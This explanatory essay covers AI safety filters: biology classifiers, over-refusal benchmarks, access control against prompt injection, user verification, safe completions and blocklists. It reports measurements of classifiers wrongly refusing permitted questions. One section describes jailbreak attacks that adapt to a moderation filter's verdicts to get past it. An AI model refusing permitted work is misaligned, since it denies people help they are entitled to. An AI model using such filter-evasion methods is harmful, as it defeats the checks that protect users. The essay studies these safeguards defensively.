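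That month Anthropic replaced the classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the model. In the company's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback.

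When fallbacks fall by 85 per cent, false alarms may fall by a different amount. Suppose the old classifier flagged 900 harmless requests and 100 that Anthropic wants to block, and the new one flags 150 in all. If these include all 100, only 50 false alarms remain, a cut of 94 per cent. If the new classifier misses 20 of the 100, 70 false alarms remain. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't give a miss rate or say how often fallbacks happened before or after the change.

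About six months before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on another model. A rate that low depends on how much the rules prohibit as well as how well the classifier applies them. Biology also has cases that no wording of the rules can settle. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine developer and an attacker could send the same request, which is why Anthropic wants to check who biologists are before giving them access.

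### Trained models that react to keywords

A classifier that judges words in context can still give some of them too much weight. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of English prompts for measuring this fault. It has 250 safe prompts, many of which use alarming words innocently, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Researchers later built larger sets and sets for particular fields.

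Chen's test uses Chinese questions about law and compliance, such as whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform is a crime under a particular article. Questions like this mention a crime because the person asking wants to obey the law. The test has 238 permitted questions and 369 prohibited requests.

| Classifier | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Laya, no training on such questions | 85 of 238 (35.7%) | 57 of 369 (15.4%) |
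| Word statistics, trained on such questions | 14 of 238 (5.9%) | 14 of 369 (3.8%) |
| Laya, trained on such questions | 1 of 238 (0.4%) | 6 of 369 (1.6%) |

Laya is a small language model designed for making decisions. Without special training, it did far worse than a program that mostly counts words, so processing words in context isn't enough to make a good filter. CLM-8B, also without special training, flagged 215 of the 238 permitted questions. It converts the message and the safety rule into vectors separately, so it can't relate individual words in one to words in the other.

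Chen also changed the wording to see what caused the false alarms. When he kept the alarming words but varied whether the text was a legal question or an attack, untrained Laya gave both a risk score above 0.88. The trained version gave the legal questions 0.003 and the attacks 0.992. Adding criminal-law terms to neutral questions greatly increased the untrained model's false alarms but had almost no effect on the trained one.

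The improvement was at first limited to legal questions. On 2,100 questions about other kinds of harm, Laya's accuracy fell from 60.3 to 56.8 per cent after the legal training, partly because it became worse at recognising everyday insults. Mixing 458 general examples into the training raised accuracy to 65.1 per cent, but the model still flagged about one in five of the permitted questions in this set. The very low rate on legal questions comes from a test that Chen built himself, with training and test questions from the same collection.

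GLiGuard has the same weakness. Its worst result on model responses was on XSTest, where its F1 was 74.3, while an older guard model more than 20 times its size scored 94.7. Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed some of its errors. It flagged a person who wondered whether to "charge" for a newsletter, apparently because the word can also refer to crime. It also classified a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate, although the question had no obvious keyword to explain the error.

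### Disputed labels

Some of GLiGuard's apparent errors may be labelling mistakes in the tests. Zaratiana and colleagues found prompts labelled safe in a benchmark although they asked for a hit man or described a planned theft. GLiGuard had flagged them, and each counted as a false alarm. Other prompts were labelled unsafe for no clear reason. One asked for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a character in *The Lord of the Rings*. Another was "Are you doing well today?", whose label was probably based on the conversation it came from.

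Zaratiana and colleagues conclude that GLiGuard's actual false-alarm rate is lower than the benchmarks indicate. They may be right, but they are judging their own model on errors they selected, and they don't count how many labels were wrong. Wrong labels can also make a classifier look better than it is if it makes the same mistake as the labeler, and reviewing only the cases where the two disagree won't reveal this.

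Wrong labels matter most when the real error rate is low. Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts labelled as permitted, and 100 of the labels are wrong. A classifier that judged every prompt correctly would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The bank in the earlier example needed a rate below 0.08 per cent for half of its refusals to be correct, and this test couldn't show whether a classifier had achieved it.

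### A mathematical check on the last layer

Kezins and colleagues tried to replace testing with proof. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each of their three classifiers and recorded the final vectors. Then they drew a box around these vectors, with a lowest value $l_i$ and a highest value $u_i$ for each number, and asked whether every point in the box would score above the threshold. (They first rotated the axes so that the box fitted more tightly.)

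The answer takes one short calculation, because the lowest total in the box is always at a corner. There, every number with a negative weight has its highest value and all the others have their lowest:

$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{w_i \ge 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i$$

Suppose a vector has two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and no constant. In a box where the first number lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 4, the lowest total is $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 4 = -2$, which gives a score of 0.12. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the box fails.

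All three classifiers failed at both the ordinary and the lower thresholds, and failed again when the researchers drew several smaller boxes around groups of similar texts. But a failure doesn't show that an attacker could write a text that gets through, because the corner may be far from the vector of any real text, and Kezins and colleagues have no way to turn it back into words.

They did find real misses among the 10,000 toxic texts, some with scores between 0.002 and 0.070, below every threshold they used. A box drawn around all 10,000 vectors was therefore bound to fail, and the proof added nothing they couldn't learn by running the classifiers. A small test can overlook such misses. The Llama classifier had caught all 100 toxic texts in the earlier test, but a classifier that misses 3 per cent of such texts would still catch all 100 about one time in 20.

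Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and calculated the share of each distribution that would score above the ordinary threshold, which was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. The BERT classifier had caught 86 of 100 toxic texts in the test, so these estimates depend heavily on how well the distributions fit. The method covers only the last layer and the kinds of harm that appear among the 10,000 texts, and the researchers didn't apply it to any deployed product.

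### Filters and attacks in one system

Researchers have often tested jailbreaks on a language model alone, although a company may filter both the requests and the answers. Xin and colleagues tested the model and filters together. They collected 417 prohibited requests, paired each with a permitted one on the same topic, and first measured how six filters handled the undisguised requests.

| Filter | Prohibited requests caught | Permitted requests blocked |
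|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

InjecGuard's developers designed it mainly to detect hidden instructions, so its low recall isn't surprising. PromptGuard blocked everything. The permitted requests, such as one for a history of bomb technology, were deliberately similar to prohibited ones, so the false-alarm rates would be lower in ordinary use. Xin and colleagues concluded that the filters go beyond simple keyword matching but still react to certain words.

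The researchers then ran ten published kinds of attack against seven language models from 2023 and 2024. Without a filter, one automated attack succeeded against the model Mistral-7B 98 per cent of the time. When LlamaGuard checked both the requests and the answers, 8 per cent of the attempts got past it. With o3 as the filter, only 1 per cent did. Nearly every kind of attack could be detected by at least one filter. That finding rests partly on PromptGuard, which also flags harmless requests, but o3's results support it too.

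Those attacks were not designed to evade the filter. In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues changed the automated attack so that it kept trying until its output also passed OpenAI's moderation service. This raised the average number of attempts from 2.0 to 3.4.

| Attack on Mistral-7B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No filter | 97.6% |
| Filter in place, attack ignores it | 28.4% |
| Filter in place, attack uses its verdicts | 88.3% |

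Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that filters meaningfully increase the effort an attack takes. But the attack needed less than twice as many attempts, and a program makes those automatically. The researchers tested only one filter this way, and it had missed almost a quarter of the undisguised requests, so a better one might hold up longer. This filter seemed to stop about 70 per cent of otherwise successful attempts when the attack ignored it, but it stopped fewer than 10 per cent once the attack could use its verdicts.

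## Controls that do not depend on recognising the request

A person refused by a pattern filter or a classifier can rephrase the request. Some controls work however the request is worded. For example, if a bank's assistant can't retrieve a customer's address for a stranger, he can't get it by rephrasing.

### Retrieving only the customer's own record

Suppose the assistant gets customer data by calling a small program, `get_record`. In the simplest design, the language model passes a customer's name to the program, which returns that customer's record. When the stranger asks where Maria Keller lives, the model can fetch her address, and only its instructions and the bank's filters keep it from telling him.

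In a safer design, the bank's server stores the customer's number when he logs in. The program always uses that number, and `get_record` doesn't accept a name.

| Who types what | Filter for "home address" | Record the assistant can retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger: "Where does Maria Keller live?" | miss | the stranger's |
| A stranger: "Wo wohnt Maria Keller?" | miss | the stranger's |
| Maria Keller: "What is the home address of Maria Keller?" | false alarm | Maria Keller's |
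| Anna Berg: "Is Annie Berg's home address up to date?" | false alarm | Anna Berg's |

The safer design avoids both kinds of error in the table because it uses the login, which a text-only filter doesn't have. The theorem about time-lock puzzles doesn't weaken this protection either. A request hidden in a puzzle may get past a fast filter, but the model still can't retrieve another customer's record after solving the puzzle.

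The check has to run outside the model, because if the model supplied the customer number, a cleverly worded message might get it to supply the wrong one. The bank has to apply the same rule to everything else the assistant can search, such as notes of phone calls. If Maria Keller's address is on a public web page in the model's training data, the model may be able to state it without calling `get_record`.

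Access control can also refuse people who are entitled to a record and admit people who are not. A son who manages his mother's account under a power of attorney can't get her record until the bank has registered his authority. Somebody who has stolen Maria Keller's password can get her address immediately.

Employees are harder to restrict because their work requires other people's records. The bank could limit each employee to the customers whose files they have open. Rewording a request would not bypass this rule, but the rule would still produce the 5 misses and 15 false alarms of the earlier example, because an open file is only a rough sign that an employee has a proper reason to ask.

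### Levels of trust

Glukhov and colleagues extend access control to systems with several users, models, tools and files. They adapt two security models from the 1970s. The Bell–LaPadula model protects confidentiality, meaning that people can't read what they shouldn't, and the Biba model protects integrity, meaning that untrusted sources can't corrupt trusted data. Every user, model, tool and file gets a level on a single scale of trust, and four rules apply:

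- A tool carries out instructions only from users and models at its own level or higher.
- Users and models can read files only at their own level or higher, and can use tools only at their own level. Tools can also read only at their own level or higher.
- Users, models and tools can change files only at their own level or lower.
- Users and models can create files and tools only at their own level or lower.

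These rules protect integrity. They address the problem that a language model can't reliably distinguish data from instructions, so it can follow instructions in an email it is supposed to summarise.

Suppose a customer's assistant and the bank's payment tool are at level 2, and an email from an unknown sender is at level 1. The assistant can't read the email, because the email is at a lower level. A separate model at level 1 can read it, but the payment tool doesn't carry out that model's instructions, and the model can't change any level 2 file. An order in the email to transfer money therefore can't reach the payment tool, and no filter has to recognise the order.

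This protection also prevents the customer's assistant from checking when he asks, "Has the electrician sent his invoice?" Glukhov and colleagues concede that such restrictions limit the framework's practical use. They allow exceptions for text that has passed a filter, but point out that judging whether an arbitrary instruction is safe for a tool brings back the undecidability problem.

The bank's address problem is about confidentiality, which needs different rules. Glukhov and colleagues say their framework is easy to adapt, but their example for confidentiality again lets users read files at their own level or higher. This rule would open the most secret files to the least trusted users. In the Bell–LaPadula model, users can read only files at their own level or lower.

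Even with that correction, a single scale can't express the bank's policy. Let $c_M$ and $c_A$ be the levels of Maria Keller and Anna Berg, and suppose that $c_M \le c_A$. Maria must be able to read her own record, so its level $r_M$ can't be above hers. Then

$$r_M \le c_M \le c_A$$

and Anna can read Maria's record too. If Anna's level is the lower one, Maria can read Anna's. The bank needs a separate compartment for each customer, and the Bell–LaPadula model does provide for compartments alongside its levels.

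### Accepting only approved requests

A blocklist lets through any wording its author didn't foresee, while an allowlist refuses it. Rare wordings therefore cause false alarms instead of misses.

Glukhov and colleagues propose prompt templates, which are a flexible kind of allowlist. Each open slot holds a variable that points to content the system stores elsewhere, so a model can handle the template without receiving the content.

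This solves part of the problem with the electrician's invoice. The level 1 model reads the email and chooses from a fixed set of summaries, including one for invoices with variables for the sender, the number and the due date. The level 2 assistant receives only the chosen summary, without the values of its variables, and an ordinary program displays those values to the customer. If the level 1 model chooses the wrong summary, the customer gets false information, but the bank has already checked what each summary can cause the assistant to do.

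Checking the templates in advance is enough only if no later step treats the contents of the variables as instructions. A program can check that a due date is a date, but a subject line can contain any sentence, including a prohibited request. If a language model later reads the subject line, the system again depends on recognising such requests.

Limiting a model's answers isn't enough to prevent it from passing on forbidden text if users can still type anything. Glukhov and colleagues describe a worst case in which the model can give only two different answers. A user could instruct a capable model to use one answer for 0 and the other for 1, and so obtain the text bit by bit. Twenty such answers would be enough to identify one address among a million. An allowlist for requests can block these instructions.

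The main drawback is the number of useful requests that no template covers. Suppose the bank's customers need help with 500 tasks, and each task's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank.

| Tasks with a template | Share of requests covered |
|---|---|
| 30 | 59% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 250 | 90% |
| 500 | 100% |

With 100 templates, the bank would turn away about a quarter of its customers' requests. Glukhov and colleagues suggest grouping past conversations to find the templates people need most, but each new template would still need checking. Replacing the model with a lookup table would remove all of the model's weaknesses, but the bank could then help only with requests it had anticipated.

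A bank can often accept the limits of an allowlist because it knows which records and tools its assistant needs. A general assistant exists largely to answer questions nobody listed in advance, so an allowlist would defeat its purpose.

### Checking who is asking

A general assistant also has no customer record to withhold. Its knowledge of viruses is in the model's weights, which process everyone's requests. Developers can remove some documents about viruses from the training data, but a model without that knowledge can't help vaccine researchers either.

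Developers can still control who uses which version of a model. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines access control as governing who can use a model, which capabilities they can use, and how the model interacts with other systems. The bank's `get_record` is an example of the third, and programmes that verify users rely on the first two.

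According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company sells one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted, through one programme for life scientists and another for computer security teams. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The test covers science broadly, and a virologist would probably run into the safeguards far more often than the small gap suggests.

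The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos and some other Claude models, with safeguards that permit more biology. Each of Anthropic's programmes has its own eligibility criteria. When Anthropic described an earlier exemption from its classifiers in 2025, its staff vetted users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate and complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information.

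OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar scheme for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. An institution applies through its account representative, and OpenAI considers its biosafety, security controls and intended use of the model. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, those with both beneficial and harmful applications. The models still block answers associated with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. Researchers, public health teams and other organisations can apply under OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* for free use of GPT-Rosalind, a life-science model, for defensive work such as disease surveillance.

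Verification can separate requests that no text filter could. Suppose a developer receives the same question about a pathogen 100,000 times, half the time from verified laboratories, and considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The last two columns give the harm as an equivalent number of false alarms. All the figures are invented.

| Who asks | Requests | Prohibited | Harm if all get through | Harm if all are blocked |
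|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 50,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 49,999 |
| Unverified | 50,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 49,900 |

A filter that receives only the text should block all of these requests, which results in a total harm of 99,899. A developer who knows which users are verified should let those users' requests through and block the rest, which reduces the total harm to 59,900.

But the vetting has to be very reliable, because five prohibited requests among the 50,000 from verified laboratories would cancel the benefit. Checking that somebody is a scientist is not enough. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked several accounts over possible weapons research. The people in its five case studies were working scientists, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, and one was affiliated with a military research institute,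 according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026).

Verification also excludes people who have good reasons to ask but don't belong to a suitable institution, such as some independent researchers. Vetted accounts are also a target for theft. Anthropic said in 2025 that it paid outside companies to search forums and black markets for signs of leaked credentials.

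### Judging the answer

In August 2025 OpenAI described another approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Developers had usually trained models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer fully or refuse. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that its safety policy allowed. The training penalised unsafe answers, more heavily for more serious violations, and rewarded safe answers for being useful. A refusal could also earn a reward if it explained the problem and offered a safe alternative.

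To see why this favours partial answers, suppose a training program scores helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1 and multiplies the two scores. A user asks about a dangerous chemical reaction, and could be a student or somebody planning an attack.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| General explanation of the reaction | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
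| Complete working instructions | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A general explanation of the reaction is the best response whether a student or an attacker is asking, so the model doesn't have to guess which. The student learns how the reaction works, and the attacker gets little that isn't in a textbook. If the model could only comply fully or refuse, it would either give the attacker the details or leave the student without an explanation.

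OpenAI reported that the method made its models safer, particularly on dual-use questions, and more helpful, and that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. OpenAI did this testing itself. It ran controlled experiments and also compared GPT-5 with o3, an older model that differed from GPT-5 in many other ways.

Safe completions still depend on a judgment about meaning, because the model has to recognise which details are dangerous. They don't prevent somebody from collecting harmless answers and combining them. They also produce some false alarms that a count of refusals would miss, such as when a toxicologist who needs exact figures gets a general explanation. OpenAI's special access programme partly makes up for the missing detail by allowing approved institutions more specific answers.

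### Reviewing accounts over time

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* explains that a single biology request can look legitimate even when it contributes to a dangerous project. A reviewer may therefore have to examine the whole account.

Suppose one user in 100,000 has such a project, and each of ten questions is twice as likely to come from that user as from an ordinary researcher. If the questions were independent pieces of evidence, the odds that the account belongs to somebody with a prohibited project would be

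$$\frac{1}{99{,}999} \times 2^{10} \approx \frac{1}{98}$$

Each question alone is almost no evidence, and even after all ten the user is very probably innocent. Real questions also aren't independent, since any virologist will ask many questions about viruses. But if the user has also hidden his location, and people with prohibited projects do this 50 times as often as others, the odds that he has such a project rise to about 1 to 2. That would justify investigating him, but not accusing him.

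The accounts in Anthropic's report showed this combination of sensitive work and concealment. Leong describes a May 2026 case in which a classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. Claude refused, and the user then tried to reach less restricted models while hiding his location. Account review therefore depended partly on a classifier, but the classifier only had to catch one message to draw attention to the rest.

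In 30 days of activity, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts of possible concern, according to Scripps News. Anthropic said it couldn't be certain whether the people behind them meant harm. A count of detected cases can't show how many went undetected.

Reviewers can choose a response that fits how certain they are. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. It says that triggering a block doesn't by itself mean a user broke the rules. It banned some of the accounts in its report and restricted others to older, weaker models. In 2025 it was already removing users who kept trying to get around Claude's safeguards, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

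One person can spread a project over several accounts, and several people can share one account. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic found requests arriving through a platform that served many life scientists, with ties to both civilian and military institutions. Closing such a shared account could cut off researchers who had done nothing suspicious.

Review also comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, and it requires the developer to keep conversations that users may want to be private. By default, Anthropic retains data from its Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. A laboratory with an unpublished discovery, or a company with an unfixed security flaw, has good reason to object to this. Anthropic is developing automated monitoring for conversations stored on the customer's own infrastructure, so that Anthropic needn't retain them. The customer would keep control of the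 data, but a program would still examine everything the customer's employees wrote.

The bank can review its employees less intrusively, because every address they obtain leaves an entry in the `get_record` log. If Anna Berg wins the lottery and 60 employees without an open file try to fetch her record that week, the bank can identify them from the log without reading their messages.

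## Where fixed patterns still do useful work

A bank that checks logins and runs a good classifier still has reasons to keep a blocklist. A new entry affects only the messages that match it, whereas retraining a classifier can change thousands of unrelated decisions. When a customer complains about a blocked message, an employee can look up the entry responsible and delete it. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, which screens text for other companies' programs, returns the matching entry with each result. If a classifier had blocked the message, the employee couldn't easily tell which words were responsible, and correcting the error might require retraining on new examples.

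A list is also quick to change. Microsoft says an edit usually takes effect within five minutes. Anthropic, by comparison, took about two months to replace the crude biology classifier on Claude Fable 5.

Matching takes very little computation, but Google Cloud's *Agent settings* warns that a list of banned phrases affects every query and increases response time. It gives no figure for the increase. Most of the delay probably comes from other steps, such as holding back an answer until the check is complete.

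These advantages help little if the list misses most prohibited requests. They matter most when the bank wants to block a particular string regardless of its meaning.

### Card numbers and passwords

Suppose the bank doesn't want customers to type full card numbers into the chat, because too many employees can read the logs. Most card numbers have 16 digits, so a simple pattern finds them, but it also matches other 16-digit numbers, such as invoice references.

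The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which lets a program rule out most numbers that aren't card numbers. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. For the short number 1834, the sum is $4 + 6 + 8 + 2 = 20$, so it passes. If somebody mistypes it as 1934, the sum is 21 and it fails.

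About one random 16-digit number in ten passes the checksum used for card numbers. If 100 messages contain card numbers and 1,000 contain other 16-digit numbers, matching the digit pattern alone has a precision of 9 per cent. Adding the checksum cuts the false alarms to about 100 and raises precision to about 50 per cent, without missing any correctly typed card number.

Even a machine with a fixed number of states can do this sum, although it can't compare two names of unlimited length. It only has to track how many digits it has read and the last digit of the running total, which takes about 160 states for a 16-digit number. The filter would miss a card number written in words, but customers rarely write one that way and have no reason to hide their own numbers from it.

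Leaked passwords suit a list even better, because a password counts as leaked only if that exact string appears in a stolen collection. When a customer chooses a new password, the bank can check it with Pwned Passwords, a free service. The bank's program first converts the password into a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of 40 hexadecimal characters. It sends only the first five characters, and the service returns the endings of all the leaked hashes that start the same way. Five characters allow $16^5 = 1{,}048{,}576$ beginnings, so with a billion leaked passwords an average reply would contain about 950 endings. The bank's program looks for its own ending among them, and the service never receives the password.

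Checking passwords against a list of reported leaks catches every leaked password except those in leaks that nobody has reported. It is less effective at catching passwords that criminals will guess. If "Summer2025!" has leaked, a criminal will probably try "Summer2026!" too, which may not be on the list.

### Exact copies of known material

Online platforms use lists of hashes to find copies of known child abuse images and terrorist videos. They can share the hashes without sharing the material.

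False alarms by chance are practically impossible with a good cryptographic hash. SHA-256, for example, has $2^{256}$ possible values, so an unrelated file has about one chance in $10^{71}$ of matching a list of a million entries. But somebody can still add the hash of a harmless file by mistake. Nobody can spot that mistake by reading the list, as they could with a list of words, because a hash doesn't show what the file contains.

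Changing a single pixel gives an image a completely different cryptographic hash. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stay similar when somebody resizes or slightly edits an image, so they catch more copies. But accepting near matches can also cause false alarms, as it does with misspelled words. Neither kind of hash can identify a new image of the same crime.

### Blocks with an end date

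Suppose the bank discovers that its assistant reveals other customers' addresses when someone asks it to fill in a delivery label. Fixing the program that retrieves records will take two weeks, but an employee can add "delivery label" to the blocklist the same day. If strangers make 40 such requests a day and the entry catches 60 per cent of them, it prevents 336 disclosures in those two weeks. If it also blocks ten permitted requests a day, it produces 140 false alarms over the same period.

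Strangers may learn to avoid the phrase, but the block only has to work for two weeks. After the fix, the entry would prevent no disclosures but would still block about 3,650 permitted requests a year. The employee should therefore give the entry an expiry date when she adds it. Otherwise the bank may depend on complaints to find old entries, much as OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's block on the name "David Mayer" only after users noticed it.

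### Blocklists in cloud services

The big cloud companies offer blocklists alongside their trained classifiers. Microsoft tells customers that its configurable filters are enough for most purposes and that a blocklist is for terms specific to their own use.

Microsoft's list limits vary by product. The AWS console limits each entry to three words, and AWS's *GuardrailWordConfig* adds a limit of 100 characters.

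| Service | Maximum number of entries | Maximum length of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 10,000 | 3 words, 100 characters |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 10,000 across all lists | 128 characters |
| Microsoft Foundry | 10,000 in each list | 1,000 characters |

The length limit can matter more than the number of entries. Foundry accepts regular expressions, so the single entry `(home|street|postal) address(es)?` covers six phrases that would need six entries in AWS's word filter.

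According to Google Cloud's *Configure the assistant*, Gemini Enterprise customers can choose substring or whole-word matching for each banned phrase. Those who know about the Scunthorpe problem can avoid it by choosing whole-word matching. Customers can also have the filter ignore accents, so that "cafe" matches "café".

A short blocklist entry can easily match harmless text. In an example from Microsoft's guide to Azure AI Content Safety, the entry "bleed" matches the threat "I want to beat you till you bleed". The same entry would also match "Why do my gums bleed?"

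Users learn different things from a block depending on where it happens. When Foundry blocks a prompt, it returns an error message whose explanation ends with "Please modify your prompt and retry". This helps honest customers, but it also helps a stranger trying to get around the filter with another wording. When Foundry finds a listed phrase in an answer, it cuts the answer off there. If the bank displays answers as the model writes them, a customer may already have read everything before the phrase.

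### China's keyword libraries

China has a national standard that specifies how large a blocklist should be. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to services for the public and supports their registration with the authorities. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

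The standard calls for a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, which the provider updates at least once a week. The library should include at least 200 keywords for each of eight kinds of political and social risk, such as incitement to subvert state power or the promotion of terrorism, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500 keywords, so providers can choose how to distribute the other 7,500.

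These figures come from an appendix of assessment methods marked "for reference". The main text is less specific. It requires providers to use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type, and to suspend service for people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content. For models that run on a user's own device, it requires technologies such as keyword libraries to check the output. A word list is a natural choice there because a phone has less computing power than a data centre.

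The Standardization Administration of China doesn't treat a large keyword library as proof that a service is safe. The appendix also describes tests of the model's behaviour.

| Test | Size of question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
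| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

Providers should update all three question banks at least once a month. The third includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. A provider that refused every message mentioning one of these subjects would do well on the second test but fail the third. Under a similar rule in the main text, providers should answer all questions except those that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content.

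A sample of 300 gives only a rough measure, so a service that wrongly refuses 7 per cent of such questions would still pass about one time in ten.

The safety test has another weakness in its technical check, which may use keywords. If a provider used the same keywords to filter answers and to grade them, unsafe answers that the filter missed would be graded as safe. The test also includes a manual check of at least 1,000 questions, which guards against this. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University research group that published the English translation, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition in its AI industry.

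### When two filters work together

A bank that has both a blocklist and a classifier must decide what happens when they disagree. Suppose the blocklist has a recall of 0.70 and the classifier 0.95. If their errors are independent, the combined recall is

$$r_{\text{both}} = 0.70 \times 0.95 = 0.665$$

when both must flag a request before the bank refuses it, and

$$r_{\text{either}} = 1 - 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.985$$

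when either is enough. Suppose also that the blocklist flags 2 per cent of permitted requests and the classifier 1 per cent, and that 100 of 100,000 messages are prohibited.

| What the bank refuses | Prohibited requests caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the blocklist flags | 70 | 1,998 | 3% |
| Whatever the classifier flags | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Only what both flag | 66.5 | 20 | 77% |
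| Whatever either flags | 98.5 | 2,977 | 3% |

The recall figures would change little if the errors weren't independent. When both the blocklist and the classifier must flag a request, recall would stay between 0.65 and 0.70 however their errors overlap. But the number of false alarms could range from 0 to 999. A classifier that is too sensitive to alarming words will tend to flag the same harmless messages as the blocklist. If every false alarm from the classifier also matched the blocklist, precision would be about 6 per cent instead of 77.

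If the blocklist selects which messages the classifier examines, the bank refuses only messages that both flag, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the blocklist's. Even a perfect classifier would catch only 70 of the 100 prohibited requests, because it would never receive the other 30. Anthropic's cascade has a similar limit, but its first stage is a trained probe that doesn't depend on a fixed list of words.

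A bank might still choose the cascade because it is cheap. The classifier examines only the 2,068 messages that match the list. At the price of the o3 filter in the earlier example, that costs about $20, compared with $960 for all 100,000 messages. Running the classifier on every message would catch another 28.5 prohibited requests for the extra $940, or about $33 each.

The bank could also run the blocklist first without limiting recall, by refusing every message that matches and sending all the others to the classifier. Azure AI Content Safety has a setting for this, which skips the classifiers once an entry matches. This arrangement gives the bank the higher recall of 0.985, but it saves only about 2 per cent of the classifier's work and keeps all of the blocklist's false alarms.

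Other fixed rules can cause the same problem as a blocklist. Google's Conversational Agents service can use a language model to check whether a query is malicious, but customers can set a minimum query length for this check. The service treats shorter queries as safe because, Google Cloud explains, they are ambiguous and easy to misclassify. "Where does Maria Keller live?" has 29 characters. If the bank set the minimum at 30, the language model would never check that question, however good it was at recognising such requests.

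### A blocklist for training data

O'Brien and colleagues used such a cascade to keep dangerous biology out of their training data. Its first stage was their list of 6,178 terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents. In the full design, every document the list flags goes to a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents, and the classifier decides whether to remove it.

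The list flagged 8.4 per cent of the documents for the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent for the final phase, which contained more specialised text. The word search can run on ordinary processors, so the classifier needed graphics processors only for the flagged documents. It used an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. Examining every document would have taken about 10 per cent, assuming that flagged documents are of average length. They are probably longer, which would make the saving somewhat smaller.

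The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and compared two filters. The strong filter removed every document that matched the blocklist. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it also used the classifier, which cleared almost half of the matches, so the filter removed only 4.96 per cent of the documents. Since both filters used only the list for most of the training, the results are mainly evidence about the blocklist.

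Both models lost much of the targeted knowledge. When they had to rate each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The effect of the filtering also persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred.

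The list came from a document collection published with the benchmark used for these tests, so it may work less well on dangerous knowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover.

The filtered models could still answer the questions if the prompt included a passage with the answer. That is a weakness if anyone can download the model and add a search tool. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that keeps control of its model could benefit from this by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. A vaccine researcher, for example, could then get help that the model can't give from memory.

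A blocklist works much better on scientific papers than on chat messages partly because papers are longer. Suppose a text on the forbidden subject contains an average of $\lambda$ terms from the list, scattered independently. The chance that it contains at least two is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}(1 + \lambda)$$

This is 99.7 per cent for a paper with an average of eight terms and 26 per cent for a short question with an average of one. The scientists also had no reason to avoid the terms when writing their papers, and they couldn't reword a paper after the filter had removed it.
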